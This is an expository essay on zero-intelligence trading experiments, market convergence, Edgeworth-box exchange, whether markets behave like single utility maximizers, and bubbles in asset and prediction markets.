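People's prices may also converge because of the Marshallian path, since people tend to make the most profitable trades first. To test this, Brewer and colleagues designed a market in which the path cannot form. As soon as a buyer used a value, the software gave the same value to another buyer, and it did the same with sellers' costs. It also reassigned any value or cost that went unused for two minutes. The values and costs on offer therefore stayed the same, so the range of possible prices never shrank.

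Brewer and colleagues ran three sessions of two to three hours, each with 16 Caltech undergraduates, who earned about $30 on average. The students knew that new values or costs could appear on their screens at any time, but not that the software was recycling them. Trading ran continuously, without separate periods. Once or twice per session, the experimenters changed the whole set of values and costs without announcing it. They also ran between 1.4 and 1.8 million ZI-C trades with each set.

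The first set had the same values and costs as the market described above, with an equilibrium price between 55 and 60. Prices averaged 81.2 in the students' first 100 trades (standard deviation 9.2) and 63.4 in their last 93 trades with this set (standard deviation 2.5). ZI-C prices averaged 78.3, with a standard deviation of 26. Neither ZI-C figure changed over time because the market was the same before every trade, so each price was an independent draw from the same distribution. Ruijgrok's formula gives a similar average, between 76 and 77, if the highest permitted price is 200.

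The results for all six sets of values and costs are below. The students' figures cover the last block of trades that Brewer and colleagues report for each set, and these blocks range from 38 to 93 trades. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Set | Equilibrium price | Students | ZI-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 to 60 | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26.0) |
| 2 | 180 to 185 | 164.7 (6.4) | 176.8 (22.0) |
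| 3 | 55 to 60 | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (40.7) |
| 4 | 180 to 185 | 172.5 (8.8) | 169.6 (31.0) |
| 5 | 80 to 85 | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (40.6) |
| 6 | 205 to 210 | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (31.9) |

The students' prices were much less spread out than the programs' in every case, but the students had less of an advantage in average price. Both groups' averages missed the equilibrium in the same direction each time, and with the second set the programs' average was closer to it. That comparison is a little unfair to the students, who made only 49 trades with this set after a sudden change from much lower prices.

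The evidence that the students' prices settled down is strong, but the evidence that they settled at the equilibrium is weaker. With the first set, average prices stayed between 62 and 65 for almost 500 trades, just above the equilibrium range. With the third set, they were still falling when the set changed, so they might have come closer to the equilibrium with more time.

Brewer and colleagues suggest using a different equilibrium for such a market, one that counts each value and cost as many times as it appeared on someone's screen. A value of 140 that buyers use repeatedly then counts for more than a value of 50 that nobody uses, which raises demand and the predicted price. This adjusted equilibrium fits the students' prices better than the ordinary one. But it can only be calculated afterward, from a record that depends on who traded, so matching it is an easier test than matching a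 prediction made in advance. The adjusted equilibrium also matches the average ZI-C price fairly well (80 compared with 78.3 for the first set), which Brewer and colleagues admit is puzzling.

They conclude that the Marshallian path causes prices to converge in ZI-C markets but is not essential in markets with people. People must therefore contribute something beyond obeying the no-loss rule. The experiment does not identify what that is, though the students' first 100 prices offer a clue. These were even higher on average than the programs' prices, so the students did not start out with a better idea of the equilibrium but improved as they traded.

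Programs that learn a little can bring prices close to equilibrium in a market that never closes. In *The effects of periodic and continuous market environments*, Chaggar, Noble and Cliff simulated such a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers using the ZIP rule. Traders received new units at staggered times instead of all at once at the start of each day. Over 500 runs, prices settled around the equilibrium price of $2.00, much as they did in a market with separate days, though from the seventh day on, prices in the market with separate days were about 24 percent closer to equilibrium.

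This was an easier test than the one with the students. Traders who had used their unit dropped out until they received another, so supply and demand still changed after each trade. The market was also symmetric, which makes it easier for the average price to match the equilibrium price. Still, the result suggests that prices can converge without a daily reset if traders adjust their margins to recent quotes.

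### Spread and distance from equilibrium

Gjerstad and Shachat compared how much prices varied within a period in ordinary double auctions, where units are not replaced. For each kind of trader, they took the standard deviation of prices in each period and reported the median:

| Traders | Periods | Median standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ZI-C programs | 150 simulated periods | 8.53 |
| People | Periods 6 to 15 of five sessions | 1.70 |
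| Belief-learning programs | All 15 periods of ten simulations | 1.74 |

The belief-learning programs use past quotes and trades to estimate how likely others are to accept each price, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. If a seller with cost 5 estimates a 20 percent chance that an ask of 8 will be accepted and an 80 percent chance for an ask of 6, the expected profits are 0.60 and 0.80, so it asks 6. The programs quote at random times that depend on the expected profit and on how much of the period is left.

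Leaving out the first five periods makes the human traders look better, because they had already had time to learn. But the figure for the belief-learning programs is almost as low, even though it includes their early periods. A simple model of learning was therefore enough to remove about four-fifths of the variation in ZI-C prices.

A small standard deviation only shows that prices are close to one another. They could all be close to the wrong price. Smith's convergence coefficient, which Niu and Parsons describe as a way to judge how closely artificial traders approach human performance, measures the distance from the equilibrium price p₀ instead. It is the square root of the average squared distance, as a percentage of the equilibrium price. The average squared distance has two parts, which appear under the root:

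$$\alpha = 100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{s^2 + (\bar p - p_0)^2}}{p_0}.$$

Here s is the standard deviation of prices and p̄ is their average. Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison concerns the first part, and Cliff and Bruten's criticism concerns the second, which is zero in a symmetric ZI-C market. Both parts can be large when the traders are ZI-C.

In the first market with replaced values and costs, taking 57.50 as the equilibrium price, the coefficient was about 58 percent for the ZI-C programs. For the students, it fell from about 44 percent in the first 100 trades to 11 percent in the last 93. Most of the students' remaining error came from the average price being too high, while most of the programs' error came from the spread of prices.

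### What counts as convergence

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "convergence" means. Four definitions appear in this debate:

| Definition | Used by | Do ZI-C prices converge? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices at the end of a period are closer to equilibrium than prices at the start | Gode and Sunder | Often, but not if traders are all alike or units are replaced at once |
| The average price is at equilibrium | Cliff and Bruten, as a test of ZI-C traders | Only if errors above and below it cancel |
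| After several periods, nearly all prices are close to equilibrium | Smith, and Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1998) | No |
| Prices move closer to equilibrium, their spread falls, and they follow the equilibrium when it shifts | Brewer and colleagues | Not if units are replaced at once, although the average follows a shift |

Gode and Sunder's claim is therefore defensible under the first definition, in markets where the Marshallian path can form. Gjerstad and Shachat think this definition is contrived. They imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer of the day pays $624, the next $371, the third $736, and so on until the last pays $514, which happens to be close to equilibrium. The next day, the process starts again. Few people would say that the price of grain on this exchange had converged.

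The third definition is closest to what surprised Smith in 1962. ZI-C traders cannot reproduce that result in any market where their first quotes are widely spread, because they carry nothing over from one period to the next. The range of prices does narrow within a period, but this is better described as an effect of who is left to trade than as the discovery of a price.

Random traders can thus allocate units efficiently without reaching the equilibrium price. The flat-supply market is an extreme case. All the buyers value a unit at 10 and all the sellers have a cost of 5, so every trade produces a surplus of 5 and nobody can displace a better trader. If the ZI-C traders have enough time, every buyer gets a unit and efficiency is 100 percent. Yet the average price is 6.93, above the equilibrium price of 5, and it stays there however many times the market opens. The wrong price doesn't reduce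 the surplus here because these traders don't respond to it.

Outside such a market, wrong prices can do damage later. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that the path of prices affects sellers' profits, which affect how much capacity firms build. A firm that can make a unit for 5 and sees units selling for 6.93 on average has reason to enter, even though the market already has more sellers than buyers.

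## Two-good economies and whether a market has one utility function

In every auction described so far, the experimenter fixed what each unit was worth to each trader, so a badly priced trade mainly moved money from one trader to another. Outside the laboratory, what people will give for one good depends on how much they have of everything else. Someone who overpays for bread has less left for cheese, which changes the trades they will accept afterward. Random traders might not allocate goods efficiently under these conditions. Even if they do, their combined trades might not match the choices of a single coherent person.

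### The Edgeworth box

Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 peppers and 12 mushrooms between them, and no money. Alice starts with 4 peppers and 8 mushrooms, and Bob with 8 peppers and 4 mushrooms. They like both foods, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is p²m and Bob's is pm².

Economists draw this situation as an Edgeworth box. Here the box is a square with sides of 12 units, and each point in it represents one way to divide the food. A point's horizontal and vertical distances from the bottom left corner give Alice's holdings, and its distances from the top right corner give Bob's.

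At the start, Alice would give up to 4 mushrooms per pepper in a very small trade, because her utility depends on the two foods at a rate of 2m/p. Bob would accept as little as a quarter of a mushroom per pepper, since his rate is m/(2p). Any price between these limits benefits both of them. The gains from trade run out when the two rates are equal. If p and m now stand for Alice's holdings, that happens when

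$$\frac{2m}{p} = \frac{12-m}{2(12-p)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m = \frac{4p}{16-p}.$$

Economists call this line the contract curve. Every point on it is Pareto efficient, but Alice has more of both foods at one end and Bob has more of both at the other. If neither accepts anything worse than their starting bundle, Alice can end up anywhere from about 6.7 peppers and 2.9 mushrooms to about 9.1 peppers and 5.3 mushrooms.

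One of these points is the competitive equilibrium. If everyone can trade at one mushroom per pepper, Alice wants to exchange 4 mushrooms for 4 peppers, and Bob wants to do the reverse. Alice ends up with 8 peppers and 4 mushrooms. A competitive equilibrium consists of both a price and an allocation, and is a much stricter condition than efficiency.

### Random traders in the box

Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, put random traders in boxes of this kind. Each trader can both buy and sell, and quotes a price as an angle, so that 45 degrees means one unit of the second good per unit of the first. A trader's limit ω is the angle at which a very small trade would leave utility unchanged. For such trades, the quotes are

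$$\text{bid} \sim U[0,\,\omega], \qquad \text{ask} \sim U[\omega,\,90^\circ].$$

This is the ZI-C rule, except that the limit moves after every trade. Alice's limit starts at 76 degrees (4 mushrooms per pepper) and Bob's at 14 degrees. If they quoted this way, Alice's bid would exceed Bob's ask a third of the time at first, but only 2 percent of the time once their limits were at 50 and 40 degrees. Trade therefore slows down as the gains shrink.

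In the simulations, the box had sides of length 1 and each trade moved the holdings by 0.02. Traders avoided any direction in which a step of that length would lower their utility. Trades took place at the midpoint between bid and ask. Gode and colleagues simulated four economies that differed in the traders' tastes, running each 100 times for 2,000 rounds per run.

All the economies ended within half a step of the contract curve. As long as the two traders' limits differ, some prices benefit both, and random quotes eventually produce one of them, so trade stops only when the limits meet.

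The runs usually missed the competitive equilibrium, though. Accepted prices tend to lie halfway, in degrees, between the two limits, and a path that follows this halfway direction generally reaches the contract curve at a different point. In the first economy, following it step by step leaves one trader with about 0.315 of the first good and 0.734 of the second, less of both than the 0.347 and 0.762 that trader would have at the competitive equilibrium. The final price is only about 6 percent above the equilibrium price. So, unlike in the flat-supply market, the price can end up close to its equilibrium value while the allocation is further off.

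The endpoints varied from run to run, but only in a band about as wide as one trade. A run in the first economy takes around 40 small trades, and their random errors largely cancel. Chance matters more when trades are large. Here are two ways in which trade between Alice and Bob could go:

| | First trade | Later trades | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Alice gives 2 mushrooms for 1 pepper | 2.5 mushrooms for 2.5 peppers, in small steps | 7.5 peppers, 3.5 mushrooms | 4.5 peppers, 8.5 mushrooms |
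| Run 2 | Alice gives 1 mushroom for 2 peppers | 2.5 mushrooms for 2.5 peppers, in small steps | 8.5 peppers, 4.5 mushrooms | 3.5 peppers, 7.5 mushrooms |

Every trade benefits both of them, and both runs end almost exactly on the contract curve. But Alice ends run 2 with one more of each food than she has after run 1, only because the first price was different.

Crockett's simulations in *Learning Competitive Equilibrium in Laboratory Exchange Economies* (2005) show this kind of variation on a larger scale. A computer proposed random swaps of up to a tenth of the total goods, and two traders accepted any swap that raised their utility. Crockett chose tastes that allowed trading to end anywhere along a long stretch of the contract curve. Only 5.4 percent of 1,000 runs missed the competitive equilibrium by 2.5 percent or less of its distance from the starting point. The median run missed by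 15 percent.

These traders reached efficiency without an auction, since nobody made bids or asks and better offers had no priority. Their efficiency came mostly from refusing losses and from unlimited retrading, as in the B-process, whereas Gode and colleagues credit institutions such as the double auction with turning barely rational actions into rational outcomes. Since traders in the box can correct their mistakes, the auction mainly affects which efficient point they reach.

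*Efficient allocations in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2021) proves a theorem for markets with many traders and many goods. In the model, traders submit sealed orders at prices that would leave them as well off as before. The auction matches the orders, and the process repeats from the new holdings. The allocations converge to Pareto efficient ones that every trader likes at least as much as their initial holdings, but these need not be competitive equilibria.

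### The learning needed for competitive equilibrium

Crockett, Spear and Sunder (2008), in *Learning competitive equilibrium*, give traders a small amount of memory. The economy restarts every period from the same holdings, and traders compare what they ended up with to what they started with.

After run 1, Alice and Bob both value a pepper at about 0.94 mushrooms. At that price, Alice's original 4 peppers and 8 mushrooms are worth 11.76 mushrooms, but her final holdings are worth only 10.55. She couldn't trade back to what she started with, so she has in effect subsidized Bob by about 1.2 mushrooms. Under the learning rule, she rejects any trade in later periods that would give away this much again at the same price. If Bob subsidizes Alice next time, he adopts a limit of his own.

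These limits rule out more and more of the contract curve until the outcome is close to the competitive equilibrium, where no trader subsidizes another. In Crockett's simulations, the median run reached this point in the sixth period. To follow the rule, a trader has to remember one set of prices and one amount, and know what the original holdings would be worth. That is more than a ZI-C trader can do, but far less than finding the best bundle at every price.

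People don't necessarily follow such a rule. In five-minute periods, Crockett gave students random proposals that they could only accept or reject. The students typically finished within 1 or 2 percent of the contract curve. But about 70 percent showed no sign of learning from one period to the next, and 27 of 52 accepted at least 95 percent of the proposals that improved their position, much as a random trader would.

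Some of the students were paired with a program that used the learning rule. The share of these sessions that ended within 2.5 percent of the competitive equilibrium rose from 5.6 percent in the first period to 16.7 percent in the tenth. These percentages imply 18 sessions, so the rise is from one session to three. Crockett thinks chance could almost never produce such an increase, but random traders would get three or more sessions that close about 7 percent of the time. The same trend appears at wider distances from equilibrium, which somewhat strengthens the case for learning.

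People do much better when they can name their own prices. Gjerstad (2004), in *Market Dynamics in Edgeworth Exchange*, had six buyers and six sellers trade two goods in a double auction for 12 or 15 periods. By the last period of four of the five sessions, average holdings were within 3 percent of the competitive equilibrium and average prices within 3.1 percent. The traders had taken part in a double auction before and could see every standing quote and all the prices so far. Unlike Crockett's students, who worked in pairs, they also had a choice of partners, so someone who asked for too much could lose a trade to a competitor.

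### One objective or many

With a single good and money, the experimenter assigns values in money, so everyone's gains can be measured on one scale. The efficient allocations then differ only in who has the money, so total surplus can serve as the market's utility function, and a ZI-C market comes close to maximizing it.

Without such a scale, adding up utilities gives no definite answer. Alice's utility after run 1 is about 197 and Bob's is 325, a total of 522. Run 2 swaps their utilities, so the total is the same, and at the competitive equilibrium it is 512. But we could describe their tastes just as well with the logarithms of these utilities, since this changes none of their choices. The total is then higher at the competitive equilibrium than after either run. We cannot tell from the traders' choices which total to use.

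Every accepted trade raises all these totals, because it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An observer could therefore pick any of them and see the market increase it. But the market generally doesn't bring the chosen total to its maximum, because trading stops wherever it reaches the contract curve.

The same difference appears in the auction in Pennanen's model. Each round maximizes the surplus implied by the prices in the traders' orders. When money simply adds to utility, these prices depend only on who holds which goods, so successive rounds maximize the same objective. In general, the prices also change with each trader's wealth, so each round has a new objective that depends on the outcomes of earlier rounds.

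### The same offer, accepted and refused

John Wentworth, who studies what makes systems behave like agents, wanted to know what a financial market's utility function is. He explained in episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, that even ideal markets are not expected utility maximizers. A familiar reason to think a market has a utility function is that nobody can reliably extract money from a good one, and coherence theorems link resistance to exploitation with maximizing expected utility. But those theorems assume that a system's choices do not depend on how it reached its current state, and a market's choices do.

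Nate Soares, who debated the point with Wentworth, illustrated it with two traders who have Alice's and Bob's tastes. His published holdings do not match his stated price of 3 peppers per mushroom, because he made a mistake in a derivative, but the example works with corrected numbers. At that price, Alice wants to hold 6 peppers for each mushroom she has, and Bob wants to hold 1.5.

Suppose Alice is rich, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, while Bob has 3 peppers and 2 mushrooms. An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Only Alice can supply the mushrooms, and she accepts, because

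$$180{,}000^2 \times 10{,}000 \;>\; 120{,}000^2 \times 20{,}000.$$

Now suppose Bob is rich instead, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, while Alice has 6 peppers and 1 mushroom. The price inside the market is again 3. But Bob refuses the same offer, because

$$90{,}000 \times 10{,}000^2 \;<\; 30{,}000 \times 20{,}000^2.$$

An outsider who saw only the price could not predict the answer. But the market's total holdings also differ between the two cases, and a single person might reasonably accept an offer when holding 120,000 peppers and refuse it when holding 30,000.

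The two runs in the box close this gap, since the market holds 12 peppers and 12 mushrooms after both. Suppose an outsider offers a tenth of a pepper for a tenth of a mushroom. After run 1, a pepper is worth 0.94 mushrooms to both Alice and Bob, so both refuse. After run 2, it is worth about 1.06, so either would accept. If the outsider instead offers a tenth of a mushroom for a tenth of a pepper, the answers are reversed. No utility function that depends only on the market's totals can explain this, because the answers depend on who holds what, which depends on the price of the first trade.

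Soares replied that we should look at complete allocations instead of totals. A market might have preferences about these, so that a pepper for Alice and a pepper for Bob are different outcomes. This removes the contradiction, but the market still has no preference between the results of run 1 and run 2. It stays at whichever one it has reached, because moving from the first to the second would harm Bob and moving back would harm Alice. It isn't indifferent either, since an indifferent chooser would switch for a small bribe, whereas Bob or Alice would still refuse.

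### Why such a market cannot be pumped

A market whose members all refuse losses has a weaker property than coherence, and it is easy to prove. Let u_i(t) be the utility of member i after t trades, whether these are with outsiders or with other members. Since nobody accepts a trade that lowers their utility, and a trade between others leaves a member's holdings alone,

$$u_i(0) \le u_i(1) \le \dots \le u_i(T) \quad\text{for every member } i.$$

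Suppose a series of trades returned all goods to their original owners but left the members with less money in total. At least one member would then have the same goods as before but less money, and so a lower utility. This contradicts the inequality, so no such series exists.

The proof doesn't require members to look for good trades or to be consistent about which ones they accept, so it covers ZI-C traders. It doesn't cover ZI-U traders, because a dealer could pump them by selling to them at 9 and buying back at 3, as in the earlier example. If their quotes range from 0 to 12, a quarter of their bids are at least 9 and a quarter of their asks are at most 3.

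A dealer can make some money even from traders who refuse losses, if the goods don't have to return to the same people. The dealer could buy a unit for 2 from the seller with cost 2 and sell it for 10 to the buyer with value 10. Together the two traders then have the same goods and 8 less money, but neither is worse off, because the dealer has taken only the surplus they could have shared. With the six traders of the opening example, the dealer can make at most 11 this way and can't repeat it once the surplus is gone.

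At a Pareto efficient allocation, no dealer can take money out of the market while leaving its total goods unchanged and harming no one. If one could, the members could have rearranged the goods in the same way themselves and kept the money. That would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the allocation would not have been efficient.

The committee in the opening section was open to a money pump because two members could outvote the third. If each member had a veto, nobody could pump the committee, but it would never exchange one of the three options for another, because every swap has one opponent. In an earlier essay, Wentworth proposed that a market, like a committee with vetoes, accepts a change only if no member loses by it. Its preferences therefore contain no cycles but leave many pairs of options unranked. He also argued the converse, that any system with such preferences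 behaves like a committee of utility maximizers with vetoes.

### Contracts between the members

Members of a market who can each veto trades can miss gains that all of them want. Suppose a market receives two offers. Under the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have kept the same number of mushrooms, and Alice could have given Bob one of the peppers.

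Soares argued that intelligent members who value resources would find a way to do this. He persuaded Wentworth, who withdrew his earlier claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay written with a colleague. It works through an example in which two people, John and David, share a pizza and are sometimes offered a different topping. Each of them can veto a change. Their utilities include:

| Topping | David | John |
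|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance to give up these vetoes.

Suppose that over many evenings they get ten chances to change from mushroom to anchovy and twenty to change from anchovy to pepperoni. If John allows all ten of his changes and David allows a random half of his twenty, they eat anchovy as often as before. Pepperoni has in effect replaced mushroom on ten evenings, so both are 10 points better off. The contract has also filled the gaps in their joint ranking, because where it applies, they put pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as one person could.

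*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that utility maximizers who can make contracts have an incentive to become a single utility maximizer. It also suggests to economists that if real markets have no single utility function, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its argument is not fully rigorous. The argument assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they respond to offers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that the essay considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. That rule wastes opportunities, but other alternatives to maximizing utility might not.

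The argument doesn't apply to a market of ZI-C traders, whether or not it holds for intelligent ones. ZI-C traders can't write such a contract because they neither anticipate offers nor make promises. The vetoes therefore remain, and the market's preferences still have gaps.

### Rational consumers who do not add up to one

Making the members more rational, without such contracts, does not make the market coherent either. Becker's random consumers contradicted themselves one by one, while their average purchases fitted a utility function. The reverse also happens, and the two budgets from Becker's case provide an example. Under the first, income is 100 and both goods cost 5. Under the second, income is 150 and the first good costs 10. Two consumers have these budgets and choose as follows:

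| | First budget | Second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 and 18 | 8 and 14 |
| Dan | 16 and 4 | 14 and 2 |
| Average | 9 and 11 | 11 and 8 |

Carla could not have afforded her second bundle under the first budget, and Dan could not have afforded his first bundle under the second, so neither violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. A utility function can explain each person's choices. But their average purchases violate the axiom. The second average bundle, 11 and 8, would have cost 95 under the first budget, and the first average bundle, 9 and 11, would have cost 145 under the second. No single consumer who prefers more to less could have chosen both. The average purchase of the first good even rises after its price doubles, although the compensation leaves the average consumer able to buy the old bundle.

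Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed between 1972 and 1974 that the rationality of individual consumers places few restrictions on an economy's excess demand, the amount by which the quantity people want exceeds the quantity available. Excess demand must respond smoothly to prices, depend only on relative prices, and have a total value of zero across all goods. Given any pattern that meets these conditions, one can construct an economy that produces it, except at prices close to zero, with no more rational consumers than there are goods.

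Such an economy can have several equilibria, and Walras's auctioneer may never find any of them. According to Crockett, the auctioneer's procedure always reaches some equilibrium when there are only two goods, but Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that with more goods it can fail even when there is just one equilibrium.

Economists often model a whole economy as one "representative" consumer who maximizes utility. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), the economist Alan Kirman argued that this has no plausible formal justification, even if all the individuals are maximizers. Even when a representative consumer fits the data, it may prefer one policy to another while every person it represents prefers the opposite, so an economist who judged the policies by its utility function would recommend the one that everybody likes less.

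## Asset and prediction markets with random or biased traders

Every trader so far has known what a good was worth to them. But an asset, such as a share in a company, is worth what it will pay in the future, so its buyers need beliefs about future events. A coherent market must then also behave as if it had a single set of probabilities, and auctions with assigned values can't test whether it does.

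### Prices that express beliefs

A prediction market trades contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on rain tomorrow costs 60 cents, people usually read the price as a 60 percent chance of rain. For prices to be coherent, a contract on rain and a contract on no rain must together cost $1. If traders will pay 60 cents for the first and 50 cents for the second, a dealer can sell both for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whether or not it rains.

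The no-loss rule does not protect traders from this dealer. A trader who thinks the contracts are worth 60 and 50 cents can pay those prices without breaking the rule, and loses money only when the contracts pay out. The rule worked in Gode and Sunder's markets because the values they assigned to traders were correct by definition.

How often a market makes such mistakes depends on how its traders' errors are related. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 percent, and each of 101 traders misjudges each contract by a random amount of up to 20 cents either way. One trader's error has a standard deviation of about 11.5 cents. If there are 50 contracts and nobody can hold more than one, the equilibrium price lies between the 50th highest valuation and the 51st, which is the median. Because the errors are independent, the median has a standard deviation of only about 2 cents. But if all the traders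 also overvalue the contract on no rain by 10 cents, its price will be about 10 cents too high, and adding traders won't reduce that shared error.

The same selection can make a market's attitude to risk look more consistent than its traders' attitudes. Take two lottery tickets, A and B, and a third ticket that gives its owner A or B depending on a coin flip. Someone who maximizes expected utility must value the coin-flip ticket between A and B. Suppose three traders all value A at 40 and B at 44, but value the coin-flip ticket at 47, 42 and 36. Two of them violate the theory, but if the middle trader sets the price, it is 42, which satisfies the theory. If a shared dislike of coin flips lowers all three valuations by 5, to 42, 37 and 31, the price becomes 37, which violates the theory even though one of the three traders satisfies it.

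This benefit depends on the auction's pricing rule. If the 101 traders bid what they think the contract on rain is worth, and the highest bidder pays that bid, the price will usually be almost 20 cents too high, because it is the highest estimate instead of the middle one.

ZI-C traders bid at random between zero and what they think a contract is worth, and ask at random between that value and $1, which changes the prices again. Suppose half of them believe that the chance of rain is 50 percent and half that it is 90 percent, and each is equally likely to buy or sell when its turn comes. Ruijgrok's formula then gives an average first price of about 66 cents, although the average belief is 70 percent. The gap arises because the confident buyers spread their bids from 0 to 90 cents, while the doubtful sellers spread their asks over a narrower range, from 50 cents to $1.

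The average first price for the contract on no rain is about 34 cents, so the two averages add up to $1. The prices in individual trades may not, because the contract on rain can trade anywhere from 50 to 90 cents and the contract on no rain anywhere from 10 to 50. As with Becker's consumers, the averages are coherent although the individual choices aren't. The averages also imply a 66 percent probability of rain, which no trader in the market believes.

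### Biased traders who reach the Bayesian price

Coherent beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, which means combining the evidence with how common each possibility was to begin with. Suppose an asset pays $100 in one period out of four and nothing in the others, and a forecast of its payment is right 75 percent of the time. In 16 periods, the asset pays in 4 on average, and the forecast is favorable in 3 of those. The forecast is also favorable in 3 of the 12 periods when the asset pays nothing. After a favorable forecast, the asset therefore has an even chance of paying and is worth $50 on average.

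Jamal and Sunder (1996), in *Bayesian Equilibrium in Double Auctions Populated by Biased Heuristic Traders*, simulated three asset markets with imperfect information. The traders in one market applied Bayes' rule. Those in another were empirical Bayesians, who estimate the probabilities from experience. The traders in the remaining market used two rules of thumb that psychologists had found to be biased:

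- Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how well the evidence fits it, and neglecting how common it is. In the example, someone might value the asset at $75 because the forecast is right 75 percent of the time.
- Anchor-and-adjust means starting from some number and moving away from it, usually not far enough.

According to Ladley, these rules set the range from which the traders drew their random prices. All three markets converged to the equilibrium derived for Bayesian traders, though the markets with empirical Bayesians and heuristic traders took longer.

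Jamal and Sunder stress that this happened without profit maximization, natural selection, arbitrage or "mutual cancellation of random actions". The absence of cancellation is the most surprising, since a bias that all traders share should end up in the price, as it did in the market for rain contracts. In *Why do Biased Heuristics Approximate Bayes Rule in Double Auctions?*, Sunder and Jamal offer an analytical explanation for the convergence of median prices, based on the repeated use of the heuristics.

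A simpler example, separate from their model, illustrates how repetition can remove a bias. A trader starts by valuing the asset at $75 after a favorable forecast. Each time such a forecast appears, the trader waits to see whether the asset pays $100 or nothing, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that amount. These payments average $50, so after n favorable forecasts the expected estimate is

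$$50 + 25\,(0.9)^n.$$

This is about $59 after ten forecasts and $51 after thirty. The estimate never settles completely, because each payment moves it by several dollars. But the initial bias disappears even though the trader never works out how rare the good periods are, because the record of payments already reflects how often they occur.

Jamal and Sunder conclude that the market's rationality comes from its structure and not from individuals. If traders reach the right value mostly through repetition, this conclusion overstates the auction's role. The trader in the example would reach the right value without a market, as long as the probabilities stayed the same and the payments were visible. This trader is biased at first but can learn, which a ZI-C trader cannot.

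A market's task is harder when traders have different information. In a rational expectations equilibrium, traders can infer others' private information from the price. Markets with human traders can reach such equilibria. In *Simple Agents, Intelligent Markets*, Jamal, Maier and Sunder report comparable outcomes with programs that follow a simple means-end heuristic, a rule for choosing actions that reduce the distance to a goal.

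But markets of people can also fail completely to combine their traders' information. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* describes experiments in which prices had zero correlation with the asset's true value. The prices locked into norms that had developed among the traders rather than fluctuating widely. So steady prices are weak evidence that a market has combined its traders' information. They can also be coherent without being accurate, because coherence only requires probabilities to be consistent.

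### Buyers who don't look ahead

Random traders can also go wrong when they know exactly what a unit is worth to them but have to choose when to buy it. Miller (2002), in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, put them in a market that he, Charles Plott and Vernon Smith had first tested on students in 1977. Each trading period had a Blue Season followed by a Yellow Season. Sellers had the same costs in both, but buyers valued units more in the Yellow Season. Buyers could buy extra units in the Blue Season and keep them for the Yellow Season.

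Without carryover, the equilibrium price would be $1.40 in the Blue Season and $2.00 in the Yellow Season. With it, the equilibrium price is $1.70 in both seasons, and seven units are sold in each, with four carried over. The students carried over only one unit in the first period, saw the price rise in the Yellow Season, and carried over more the next time. In the fourth period they carried over too many, and the price crashed. Efficiency was 92.6 percent in the first period and between 95 and 100 percent in the others.

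Miller's programs quoted random prices from $0 to $4 under the no-loss rule. They bought their most valuable units first, so they tended to shop for the Yellow Season before they had finished shopping for the Blue Season. Efficiency averaged 87.7 percent over 2,000 runs. In the 720 runs with nine trades in the Blue Season and three in the Yellow Season, prices averaged slightly over $2.00 at first and then fell to about $1.34.

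Nobody in this market made a loss. A buyer with a Yellow Season value of $2.45 who paid $2.10 in the Blue Season gained 35 cents. The no-loss rule compares the price with the buyer's value, but an efficient choice also requires comparing that price with the next season's.

The market lost surplus because sellers' costs were higher than necessary. The nine cheapest units for sale in the Blue Season had costs from $0.80 to $2.00, so the nine trades required at least one unit that cost $2.00 or more. The same units were available in the Yellow Season, but there were only three trades, so at least one unit that cost $1.25 or less went unsold. Supplying one fewer unit in the Blue Season and one more in the Yellow Season would have saved at least $0.75.

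Miller also tested whether the rise in demand caused the bubble. He gave buyers the same values in both seasons and each trader a single unit per season. Prices still rose above equilibrium before crashing below it, and efficiency was 88.8 percent, compared with 95.6 percent with one season. With 25 seasons, efficiency fell to 83.2 percent, and the average price declined from $2.04 in the first season to about $0.90 in the last.

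These traders ignore past prices, so a bubble doesn't require people to buy because prices have been rising. Their quotes are independent random draws, but the bubble still forms because no buyer takes the next season into account. Averaging thousands of runs removes the random variation in prices but not the bubble.

### Bubbles with an anchor

Bubbles among people can be much larger. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments in which people traded an asset with a known lifespan. *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Duffy and Ünver, 2003) modeled one version, with nine traders and 15 periods. The asset paid a random dividend averaging 12 cents at the end of each period and a further $1.80 at the end of the experiment. Its fundamental value, the average amount it had yet to pay, therefore started at $3.60 and fell by 12 cents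 per period.

The experimenters displayed this value on the traders' screens. Each trader started with cash and assets worth $13.05 in total, so those who cared only about average profit had no reason to trade. But participants traded a great deal. Prices typically started below the fundamental value, climbed well above it as it fell, and often crashed near the end. Guler, Lugovskyy and colleagues, who study ways to limit such bubbles, regard noise and limited intelligence as important contributors.

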